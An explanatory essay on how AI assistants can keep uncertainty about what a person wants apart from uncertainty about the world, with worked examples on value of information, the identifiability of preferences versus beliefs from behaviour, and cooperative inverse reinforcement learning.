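# Keeping uncertainty about what humans want separate from uncertainty about the world

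## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why does it matter which one an assistant has?

An AI assistant carries out requests for a person, and it can fail by misjudging what the person wants or by having the facts wrong. *Intent uncertainty* means not knowing what the person wants, including which reading of a request they mean. *World uncertainty* means not knowing the present state of things or what an action will bring about.

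Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant for a later flight. "Later" might mean the same evening or the following week, and only the traveller can say which. The airline's records show whether the ticket can be changed. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an agent can mishandle such a request. One agent rightly asked about the traveller's preference, but then asked for a ticket number it could have looked up, and the task stalled. Another looked up the reservation and the available flights but never found out what "later" meant, and booked the wrong flight. The paper also classifies 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by the kind of uncertainty involved. The uncertainty was about the world in 89.1% of steps and about the user in 10.9%. These tasks simulate service desks with well-stocked databases,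 so the proportions would presumably differ for a writing assistant.

### Some vocabulary

Researchers usually describe the assistant's situation in terms from sequential decision theory. A *state* describes how things are at one moment. An *action* is anything the assistant can do, including sending a message. *Transition probabilities* give the likelihood of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the assistant has seen so far. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the person's standards.

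*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to conversation. The state consists of the external world (a room, say, or a body of code) and the messages so far. The person's intent, written θ, determines the reward for each final state, and the assistant does not know θ at the start. The reward is reduced when the person has to read questions, write answers or put up with a wrong action. Intent uncertainty is then doubt about which reward function applies, and world uncertainty is doubt about the current state or the transition probabilities.

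Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "a helpful reply", so developers of language models learn a substitute from human judgements. People compare outputs, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict how highly people would rate an output. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as the tool most associated with the rapid progress of "post-training", the stage after large-scale training on web text.

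*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as a model of human preferences that "acts as a reward function". Although it fills that role in training, it is an estimate of what raters approve of, and raters judge with whatever knowledge of the facts they have.

### One belief about two unknowns

An assistant that is unsure about both what a person wants and the state of the world holds a *joint belief*, which assigns a probability to every combination of a possible wish θ and a possible state of the world *w*. Summing these probabilities over all *w* gives its belief about the wish alone, and summing them over all θ gives its belief about the world alone. An assistant keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate if it can recover both beliefs and work out how a given answer or observation would change each.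 It merges them if it retains only a single probability that its favoured action is right.

The two kinds of uncertainty can be separate and still depend on each other. Suppose an office has two meeting rooms, east and west. One is quiet and the other is bright, but the assistant does not know which is which, or whether a colleague prefers quiet or light. Each of the four combinations has probability ¼. The colleague, who knows the building, then writes, "Book me the east room." The colleague would send that message only if the east room had what they wanted. Two combinations remain, each with probability ½. Either the colleague wants quiet and the east room is quiet, or the colleague wants light and the east room is bright.

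The assistant still has no idea what the colleague prefers or which room is quiet, but learning either would now settle the other. It has no reason to learn either, because the east room is right in both remaining combinations. A report of "50% sure of the wish, 50% sure of the facts" would be accurate but would suggest the wrong course. The assistant needs a joint belief, meaning a probability for each combination of wish and facts, and this can't be worked out from the two separate percentages.

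Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the same structure. They draw the intent and the initial state of the world from separate prior distributions, so the two start out unconnected. The person then chooses messages based on both, and any message can connect them.

What an assistant should look up also depends on what the user wants. Searching for a seat for this evening is no use if the traveller wants to leave next week. Li and colleagues' system therefore works out the user's goal first, and searches the database only once its uncertainty about that goal has fallen below a threshold.

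### The ask-or-check example

The meeting room example also shows why the kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose booking the right room scores 10 points, booking the wrong one scores −10, and asking the colleague or checking the rooms subtracts 1 point. Suppose also that the colleague's answers and the room checks are always accurate.

In case A the assistant knows that the east room is the quiet one. The colleague has asked for "the better room", and the assistant gives probability 0.6 to this meaning the quiet one. Booking the east room at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking the colleague first guarantees the right room, so its value is 10 − 1 = 9. Checking the rooms gives the assistant no new information, so its value is 2 − 1 = 1.

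In case B, the colleague has clearly asked for the quiet room, and the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it is the east room. Booking immediately is again worth 2, but now asking is worth 1 and checking is worth 9.

An assistant can also have both kinds of uncertainty at once. In case C, it assigns probability 0.75 to the colleague wanting quiet and, independently, 0.7 to the east room being quiet. The east room is right if both guesses are correct or both are wrong, which has probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Only asking the colleague would leave the assistant 70% sure which room is right, while only checking the rooms would leave it 75% sure.

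| Case | Source of doubt | Act at once | Ask | Check | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the wish | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| B | the facts | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| C | some of each | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The best course is different in every row, even though the assistant's confidence in the east room is always 0.6. A policy that receives only this number has to begin the same way each time.

The rows differ in their *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result becomes if one learns something before acting. Decision analysts have used this quantity since about 1960. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a version measured in money from Schlaifer in 1959 and one measured in expected utility from Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple form of it to language model agents. The value of a question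 is the average value of the best action after hearing the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the value of the best action under the current belief. The assistant should ask only if this value exceeds the penalty for asking. In case A, asking has a value of 10 − 2 = 8, or 7 after the penalty. In case B, it has a value of 0, so asking would interrupt the colleague without improving the expected result.

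Information has value in this sense only if it could change the action, even if it matters in other ways. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet maker choosing a blend of ingredients when some recorded prices are out of date. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it wouldn't help with this decision. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and if it is unknown, even the safest choice could fall short by about 9%.

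An assistant that merges the two kinds of uncertainty loses little when asking and checking subtract little from its payoff. It can ask first, then check if its confidence is still 0.6, which yields 9 in case A and 8 in case B. The loss grows as asking and checking subtract more. If each subtracts 6, an assistant that knows which kind of uncertainty it has can still earn 4 in either case. An assistant that doesn't know, and asks first, earns 4 in case A and loses 2 in case B. If the cases are equally common, that averages 1, so it does better to book at once for 2, which is half of what it could have earned by knowing.

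Li and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that telling the two apart helps. They gave a small language model 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Averaged over the two domains, it succeeded on 17.40% with no help, 22.85% when it could only verify facts, 25.15% when it could only ask the user questions, and 28.17% when a separate component chose between the two. The difference between choosing and only asking is about five tasks, so it is only suggestive. On the airline tasks, verifying alone did slightly better than choosing (30.00% against 29.33%), but on the retail tasks it did worse than no help.

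### Single numbers in practice

Many existing methods nevertheless produce one number. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, observes that agents which state their confidence at each step typically give a single score, and that a shopping agent's score may be low for unrelated reasons. The agent may need to compare many near-identical products carefully, or it may need to ask a question because the user requested "a shirt" without giving a size or colour.

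The way language models produce text encourages this. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that a model's probabilities for the next word are an average over the tasks the user might have in mind, weighted by how likely each task is. A spread-out distribution may mean that the task is unclear, that the model lacks the knowledge, or just that the same answer can be phrased in several ways.

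*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's total uncertainty over a task as its doubt about the initial request plus its doubt about every later action and observation. These terms are distinct until they are added together. The paper also tests whether three common estimators of a model's doubt, averaged over the model's own outputs, predict failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. This shows that the usual single numbers predict failure poorly, but not that separate numbers would predict it better.

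A definition can also merge the two kinds of uncertainty. Dong and colleagues use one hidden variable for the user's "intent", which might contain the product features a shopper prefers or a patient's true medical condition. The patient does not want the condition and may well not know what it is. Merging the two did little harm in their experiments because the assistant could learn more only by questioning the user. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. If the assistant could also order a blood test, it would need to know which of its uncertainties the test would resolve.

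Uncertainty about intent concerns what a person wants, regardless of where the answer can be found. An assistant can sometimes resolve it without asking, for example by learning a traveller's tastes from past bookings. Some uncertainty about the world, however, can be resolved only by asking, because the facts exist only in people's heads. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks around such facts, such as a driver's need to be back by 10:00, which appear in no record and which the agent can learn only from a human operator. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, but also 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not, so their questions only weakly targeted the facts that mattered.

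### What the person takes the facts to be

An assistant also has to keep track of *the person's beliefs*, which are what the person takes the facts to be. These may differ both from the truth and from what the AI believes. So far the colleague has known which room is quiet. Suppose instead that the colleague is right about which room is quiet with probability 0.8, perhaps because someone recently moved the furniture. The colleague again writes "Book me the east room", and the assistant again starts with no idea of the colleague's preference or of which room is quiet.

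The east room is now the right one with probability 0.8, and booking it at once is worth 6. If the assistant asks whether the colleague wants quiet or light and hears "quiet", the east room is still the quiet one with probability only 0.8, since the colleague may be mistaken about which room is quiet, so the assistant books it anyway. If it instead checks the east room and finds that it is the bright one, the most likely explanation is that the colleague wants light, so it again books the east room. Either step alone lowers the value by 1 without changing the booking. Doing both reveals whether the room matches what the colleague wants, and is worth 8. A rule that considers one question at a time, and acts as soon as no single question would raise the expected value, would book at once and get only 6.

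The value of one piece of information often depends on what else the agent knows. In a ride-planning task from Tang and colleagues, knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that otherwise knows only the records. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, not knowing the limit can lower its result by 14% of the best result. Knowing about a deadline for one of the vehicles, by contrast, matters a good deal at first but hardly at all once the agent knows the rest.

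An assistant that doesn't model the person's beliefs draws a stronger and less reliable conclusion from the same evidence. When it finds that the east room is bright, it becomes certain that the colleague wants light. In the formal model of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for example, the person's messages depend on the intent and the actual state, and no variable represents what the person believes the state to be. An assistant built this way cannot tell a mistaken colleague from one with different tastes.

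### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

This division is easy to confuse with an older and better-known one in machine learning, between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data would not remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Before a coin toss, one cannot say whether the coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin will not help. One may be equally unsure whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but looking it up removes the uncertainty.

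Whether a doubt can be resolved is a separate question from whether it concerns intent or the world, and all four combinations occur. An assistant can find out what a traveller means by "later" by asking, unless the traveller is out of reach or has yet to decide, a possibility that *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) also raises. It can look up the rules of a ticket, but it cannot look up whether fog will delay next week's flight.

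Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the older labels, aleatoric and epistemic, are not stable for a chatbot. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and does not say in which country. The conversation so far does not determine the answer, and further training would not change that, so the doubt is aleatoric. But the chatbot could remove the doubt by asking which country the user means, so it is also epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt an argument that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models in 2009 to say that the doubt counts as epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking, then becomes aleatoric, and turns epistemic again if the chatbot thinks of another question. The label depends on what the chatbot may do next, even though the user's meaning and the release dates have not changed. The doubt is about what the user means throughout, so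 it remains intent uncertainty whether or not the chatbot can ask.

Kirchhof and colleagues also found that established definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in very simple cases. For example, a learner may have narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if defined as the number of models remaining. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) attributes part of the trouble to the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" combining two separate questions, where an uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it.

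The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" can even be swapped. A common formula splits total uncertainty into the disagreement between several models' predictions, which is called epistemic, and the average uncertainty within each prediction. Li and colleagues use the same formula with different interpretations of the user's goal instead of different models. They call the disagreement aleatoric, because it indicates that the request is unclear, and use "epistemic" for the remaining uncertainty about the world. They describe these as working labels, and the choice causes no problems within their system, but a reader who assumed the usual meanings would get the result backwards.

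Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the older terms still help during training, for instance in choosing which examples to collect next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of an agent's doubt may not matter if it has to decide immediately. In the meeting-room example, acting at once is worth 2 in cases A, B and C. The source starts to matter when the agent can delay the decision and find something out.

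*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision instead. It measures uncertainty as the expected loss from the best action available under one's current beliefs, and the usefulness of an observation as how much it is expected to reduce that loss. Measured against always booking the right room, the expected loss in each of the first three cases is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Asking reduces it by 8 in case A, 0 in case B and 2 in case C. Checking reduces it by 0 in case A, 8 in case B and 3 in case C. To calculate these figures, an assistant needs its joint belief and a list of what it could ask or look up, but it doesn't need to decide whether a doubt is aleatoric or epistemic.

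## Can behaviour alone show what someone wants apart from what they believe?

An assistant can learn about what a person wants by watching what they choose. But each choice also depends on what the person believes, and the assistant sees only the choice. Wants and beliefs are not *identified* from choices alone, meaning that even unlimited data on choices would not determine them uniquely. To separate them, the assistant has to add an assumption. If that assumption is wrong, the assistant can mistake a false belief for a preference, or a preference for a false belief.

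### A single choice

Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Ana thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and she minds getting wet twice as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, and he minds the two nuisances equally. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as 1 unit of annoyance for each of them, Ana's expected annoyance is ½ × 2 = 1 if she leaves it at home and ½ × 1 = ½ if she takes it. For Ben, the figures are ⅔ × 1 = ⅔ and ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. Both take the umbrella, and for both, leaving it at home has twice the expected annoyance of taking it.

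Watching Ana and Ben make other choices may not help. If everything that could happen in the rain matters twice as much to Ana as to Ben, they will also make the same choices about raincoats, taxis and bets on the weather.

In general, suppose a person gives probability p(s) to state s and utility u(s, x) to outcome x in that state. They rank options by expected utility, which is the sum over states of p(s) × u(s, x). For any choice of a positive number k(s) for each state, we can multiply each probability by its k(s), divide the results by their total Z so that they add up to 1, and divide each utility by the same k(s). The k(s) cancels in every term, so each option's expected utility is divided by Z and the ranking stays the same. Setting k to 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather turns Ana's probabilities and utilities into Ben's. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes scale factors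 of this kind as having exactly the same effects as beliefs.

The difference between Ana and Ben starts to matter when someone with better information acts for them. Suppose an assistant packing their bags has a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 40%. Packing an umbrella carries a loss of 0.6 for either of them. Leaving it behind carries an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Ana but only 0.4 for Ben, so the assistant should pack one for Ana and not for Ben. An assistant that had only watched the two of them would have no grounds for treating them differently. Raters' comparisons of a language model's answers raise the same problem.

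### State-dependent utility

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. To get unique probabilities, he had to assume that an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state of the world, an assumption economists call *state-independent utility*. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits Jacques Drèze, in 1961, and the game theorist Robert Aumann with explaining that the probabilities are not unique without this assumption. Schervish, Seidenfeld, Kadane and others later examined the problem in more depth.

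Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example from letters between Aumann and Savage. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose it would be worth three times as much. Her bets would then weigh recovery against continued illness at 0.1 × 3 to 0.9 × 1, or 1 to 3. She would bet exactly like a stranger who had no stake in his recovery and gave him a 25% chance.

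Savage conceded to Aumann that "the problem is serious", but was willing to accept it until something better came along. Some theorists have doubted that it is a problem at all. If the aim is to predict how the wife will bet, the stranger's 25% works as well as her own 10%. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons. An investor may want to know what a property expert expects house prices to do, without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, an assistant is supposed to combine a person's wishes with its own knowledge of the facts, so it needs to separate those wishes from the person's beliefs.

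Tsakas's own remedy is to have the wife bet on something else. Suppose her husband joins a trial that gives half the patients a drug and half a placebo, and nobody tells her which he received. She bets on which it was, once supposing he recovers and once supposing he does not. In either case she has no reason to care which he took, so these bets do reveal her beliefs. Suppose they imply a 25% chance that he took the placebo if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. Only one pair of beliefs fits these figures, a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo and 30% on the drug. Since a placebo does not affect his chances, the 10% is her original belief, and her ordinary bets will now show how much more she values money if he recovers.

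The method still relies on an assumption about what she wants, namely that she has no stake in the drug itself. This is much easier to believe than that she has no stake in her husband's recovery. But somebody has to arrange the bets, so an assistant with only a record of her past choices couldn't use the method.

### Sequences of choices

Most behaviour worth learning from is a series of choices, each of which affects what the person can do next. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a field of machine learning, and *dynamic discrete choice*, a field of economics, both try to infer what people want from such sequences. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

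In both fields the person values an action for its immediate reward and for what they expect to follow. Later rewards count for less, reduced at each step by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities in the model are the person's own beliefs about what each action leads to. Choices also vary a little at random, with better actions more likely, so an observer can tell how far apart two actions are in total value from how often the person picks one over the other.

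Take the smallest interesting case, with two states and two actions. There are four rewards, one for each action in each state. There are four transition probabilities, because each of the four combinations needs one number, the chance that the first state comes next. With the discount factor, that makes nine unknowns. The observer sees two numbers, which are how often the person picks the first action in each state. (Rawat and Rust print a general formula that gives eleven unknowns here, because it includes only two of the rewards but counts each transition probability and its complement separately. Either way there are far too many.)

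Suppose the observer somehow knows the discount factor and what the person believes about transitions. Four unknown rewards remain against two observed numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what is left over. Let π(a|s) be how often the person picks action a in state s, λ how random their choices are, γ the discount factor and T the transition probabilities. Then every reward function that fits the behaviour has the form

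r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and v(s) is the total value to the person of being in state s. Any choice of v gives a reward that reproduces the behaviour perfectly. With two states there are two free numbers, and no amount of further watching would pin them down. The behaviour shows the total value of each action relative to the others, but does not show how much of it comes at once and how much comes from what follows.

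For example, Carla goes to an evening class that ends with a certificate. She may find the class a chore, worth −1, and value the certificate at 3. Or she may enjoy the class, worth 2, and not care about the certificate. Leaving discounting aside, going is worth 2 in total either way and staying at home is worth 0, so she would go equally often. If the college stops issuing certificates, she should stay at home if she was going for the certificate, because the class alone is worth −1, but go as often as before if she enjoys the class, because it is still worth 2.

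Carla may also be attending for a certificate, unaware that the college abolished it last year. Here the difference is in what she believes, but her attendance again looks the same. An assistant could correctly predict that she will be there on Tuesday without knowing whether the news about the certificate would matter to her.

Rawat and Rust note that rewards that fit equally well predict the same behaviour while the transition probabilities stay the same, but can predict different behaviour once these change. They cite a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. One method learned a reward that had the robot's original mechanics mixed into it, and the robot failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A second method had a separate term to absorb the value of the next state, and with its reward the robot learned a new way to crawl. Fu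 and colleagues could prove that the second method recovers the true reward only for cases where the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

Some uses of a learned reward avoid this problem. Google researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The roads stayed much the same, so the recommendations were used in conditions similar to those in which the travellers had made their choices. Some predictions about new conditions are also safe. If the college pays Carla a bonus for each class, and the observer knows what the bonus is worth to her, it adds the same amount to the reward under both accounts of her motives, so the prediction is still the same under either. The problem arises when an action's results change, or when the person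 turns out to have been wrong about them.

### When the person may also be irrational

So far Ana, Ben and Carla have all chosen sensibly given what they believe, but people also procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could conclude about someone's wishes without knowing how rational that person is.

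They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all of the person's biases and limitations, including false beliefs. They start from the result that any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short instruction, so any explanation that fits the behaviour already contains a description of it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the behaviour's own shortest description. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

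- The person wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they then do.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action available.

Each explanation is the description of the behaviour plus a few instructions, so it is among the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little complexity. If someone wants to be healthy and pursues this with certain lapses, two extra minus signs turn that description into one of a person who wants to be ill but pursues illness badly, in exactly the way that produces the same behaviour.

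Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones. They give arguments for this but no proof. A full account of someone's biases needs many details. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. The main conclusion does not depend on it, though, because even if it is wrong, simplicity gives no way to choose between a sensible explanation and its reverse.

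The proof depends on the choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. This seems a mild restriction, because a language designed to favour the right answer would already contain that answer.

Watching the person in more situations may not help, because the absurd explanations can cover those situations too. Asking the person isn't enough by itself either, because an answer is also behaviour, and it is informative only if we assume that people generally try to say what they mean. Yet people work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative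 assumptions*, and hope that a few would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

### Assuming correct beliefs, or a known goal

Economists most often assume that people's beliefs about transitions are correct, which they call *rational expectations*. The observer can then estimate the transition probabilities from what happens and treat them as the person's beliefs. That leaves the four rewards and the discount factor unknown, though researchers often take the discount factor as given too. They reduce the four unknown rewards to two by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. In a study of serial fiction readers that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story at zero.

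Both assumptions can be wrong even when the model fits Carla's attendance exactly. Suppose her college has abolished the certificate and she doesn't know. An observer who assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she enjoys the class. The anchor can cause the same error even if she is fully informed. If the observer assumes that an evening at home is worth zero with or without a certificate, then the certificate can't be worth anything in itself, so the observer again concludes that she enjoys the class.

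Researchers can also take the goal as known and infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether professional players aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. They calculated each player's best serving strategy and found that most elite servers could significantly raise their chance of winning by switching to it. Rawat and Rust explain how to infer servers' beliefs from such data. Researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, they can then infer from the choice of serves how likely the server thinks each one is to lead to a win.

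Inferring someone's beliefs by assuming we know their goal can make a preference look like a belief. If we assume a tennis player only wants to win, a player who avoids a certain serve to spare a sore shoulder will seem to believe that the serve is less likely to win the point. The assumption is a good one in professional tennis because so much depends on winning. An assistant watching someone plan a holiday can't make a similar assumption, because it is trying to find out what the person wants from the holiday.

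### Watching the same person in two environments

An observer can test two explanations of an agent's behaviour by watching what the agent does after a change in the environment, if the explanations predict different behaviour after that change. Cao and colleagues show when this works for two agents with the same reward function, or one agent at two times, facing different transition probabilities or using different discount factors. If the two situations differ enough, only one reward function fits the behaviour in both, apart from a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice. If no reward function fits both, one of the assumptions is false.

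The observed behaviour gives one linear equation for each action in each state, with the values of the states as unknowns. The two situations differ enough if these equations determine the values up to a constant. If the situations are too alike, the equations may have a unique solution in theory, but small errors in estimating the behaviour will produce large errors in the rewards.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier studied an observer who can choose the environments. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as theoretically possible.

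The college's decision to drop the certificate is an experiment of this kind. If Carla stops attending, she was there for the certificate, and if she continues, she likes the class. But if she hasn't heard the news, she may keep attending for the certificate and look as if she likes the class. Cao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent knows the transition probabilities and responds to them. Their method separates immediate rewards from later ones well, but it separates wants from beliefs only if the observer can make sure that the person knows what has changed.

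### Modelling ignorance and bias explicitly

An observer can list the ways in which people may be ill-informed or irrational, and infer these together with what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that does this. Its simulated people walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. Each has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a degree of randomness in their choices and possibly a weakness for immediate pleasures. This weakness is modelled as *hyperbolic discounting*, which would lead someone to take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but to prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Some of the simulated people foresee that they will be tempted and others do not. The system calculates how probable every combination of these traits is, given the path it observed.

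In one example, a person takes a long way round to the Vegetarian Cafe when there is a shorter route past a doughnut shop. They may be avoiding temptation. The long way also leads towards a Noodle Shop, which is closed, so they may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The system keeps both explanations, along with the connection between belief and desire. If the person was confident that the Noodle Shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the path is no evidence of whether they like noodles. This is a joint belief, like the one in the meeting-room example, except that one of the unknowns is now what the person believed.

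Evans and colleagues compared the system's conclusions with those of human judges. They asked 31 people to explain a walk that ended at a doughnut shop on the way to the cafe, and 40 to explain the walk that took the long way round. For both walks, people's three most common explanations were also the three that the system rated highest. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. The system put the probability that this person really preferred the cafe at 0.59, and 54% of 50 judges agreed that they did. A version of the system that did not model temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

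The 54% is 27 out of 50 people, which is hardly evidence of a shared judgement. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the system reasons somewhat as people do. The walkers were drawings on a map, so they had no true preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among the priorities for further work.

The system's conclusions depend on its list of possible shortcomings and the initial probability it assigns to each. For instance, lowering the initial probability of highly random behaviour raises the 0.59. The list and probabilities are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Evans and colleagues write them into the program, where anyone can inspect them. The system would treat a failing that is not on the list, such as misreading the map, as a preference or as randomness. When there are too few actions to single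 out one explanation, the system reports several.

### Decisions under known uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that, in some conditions, a person's preferences are easier to infer from their decisions when they are unsure of the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so letting that traveller through reveals nothing about an official's preferences. If the traveller has some of the symptoms and no test, officials who care most about public health will choose quarantine, and those who care most about freedom of movement will not.

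Their main example is a doctor in an emergency room who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c and failing to treat a heart attack carries a loss of 1 − c, where c lies between 0 and 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c), so treating is better when q is above c. An observer who sees enough decisions at different values of q can find the value at which the doctor starts to treat, which is c. If every patient's condition were obvious, q would always be 0 or 1, and any value of c would fit the doctor's decisions.

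Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs. If all values of q are equally common among the patients, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the doctor's threshold are only a tenth as common, the number rises to 738, because even a large number of clear cases adds almost nothing to the estimate.

The same approach would distinguish Ana from Ben. If both relied on the same forecast, Ana would start taking her umbrella when the chance of rain passed one in three, and Ben when it passed one in two. In the original example, the observer could not see what either of them believed about the rain. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the person and the observer both know the probabilities, but acknowledge that an observer seldom does in practice.

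They relax the assumption of perfect decisions in one way. The doctor may, for example, look only at blood pressure and heart rate in the patient's records. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, they need to see about as many decisions as before. If not, the observer can still recover c under some further conditions, but needs many more decisions. In both cases the doctor must still make the best possible use of the information they consider.

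These models don't cover a doctor who consistently overestimates the danger. Suppose a doctor starts treating patients once their true chance of a heart attack reaches 20%. The doctor may know that the chance is 20% and consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Or the doctor may consider the two mistakes equally bad and believe that these patients have a 50% chance. Better statistics would correct the doctor's decisions in the second case but leave them unchanged in the first. An observer could tell these cases apart by having the doctor write down an estimate for each patient before deciding, as long as the doctor reports it honestly.

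## Where do assistance games put each kind of uncertainty?

Carla and the emergency-room doctor acted as if nobody were watching. But people who have an assistant often act partly to inform it, and the assistant can ask questions and take actions of its own. An *assistance game* models this situation as a person and an AI assistant who share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The original version covers intent uncertainty and leaves out nearly all world uncertainty. Later versions include both, which changes some of the original conclusions.

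### The original game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

- a set of world states s
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the assistant's
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, each standing for something the person might want
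- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a prior probability for each combination of θ and starting state
- a discount factor γ

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both parties see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The assistant has no goal of its own, so it gains from learning θ, and the person gains from teaching the assistant about it.

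In this game the assistant always knows the present state and the transition probabilities. The only uncertainty about the world is chance in what happens next, which neither party can reduce by investigating. The person sees the state too, so their beliefs always match the facts. The game therefore can't represent Carla attending class for a certificate that the college has abolished.

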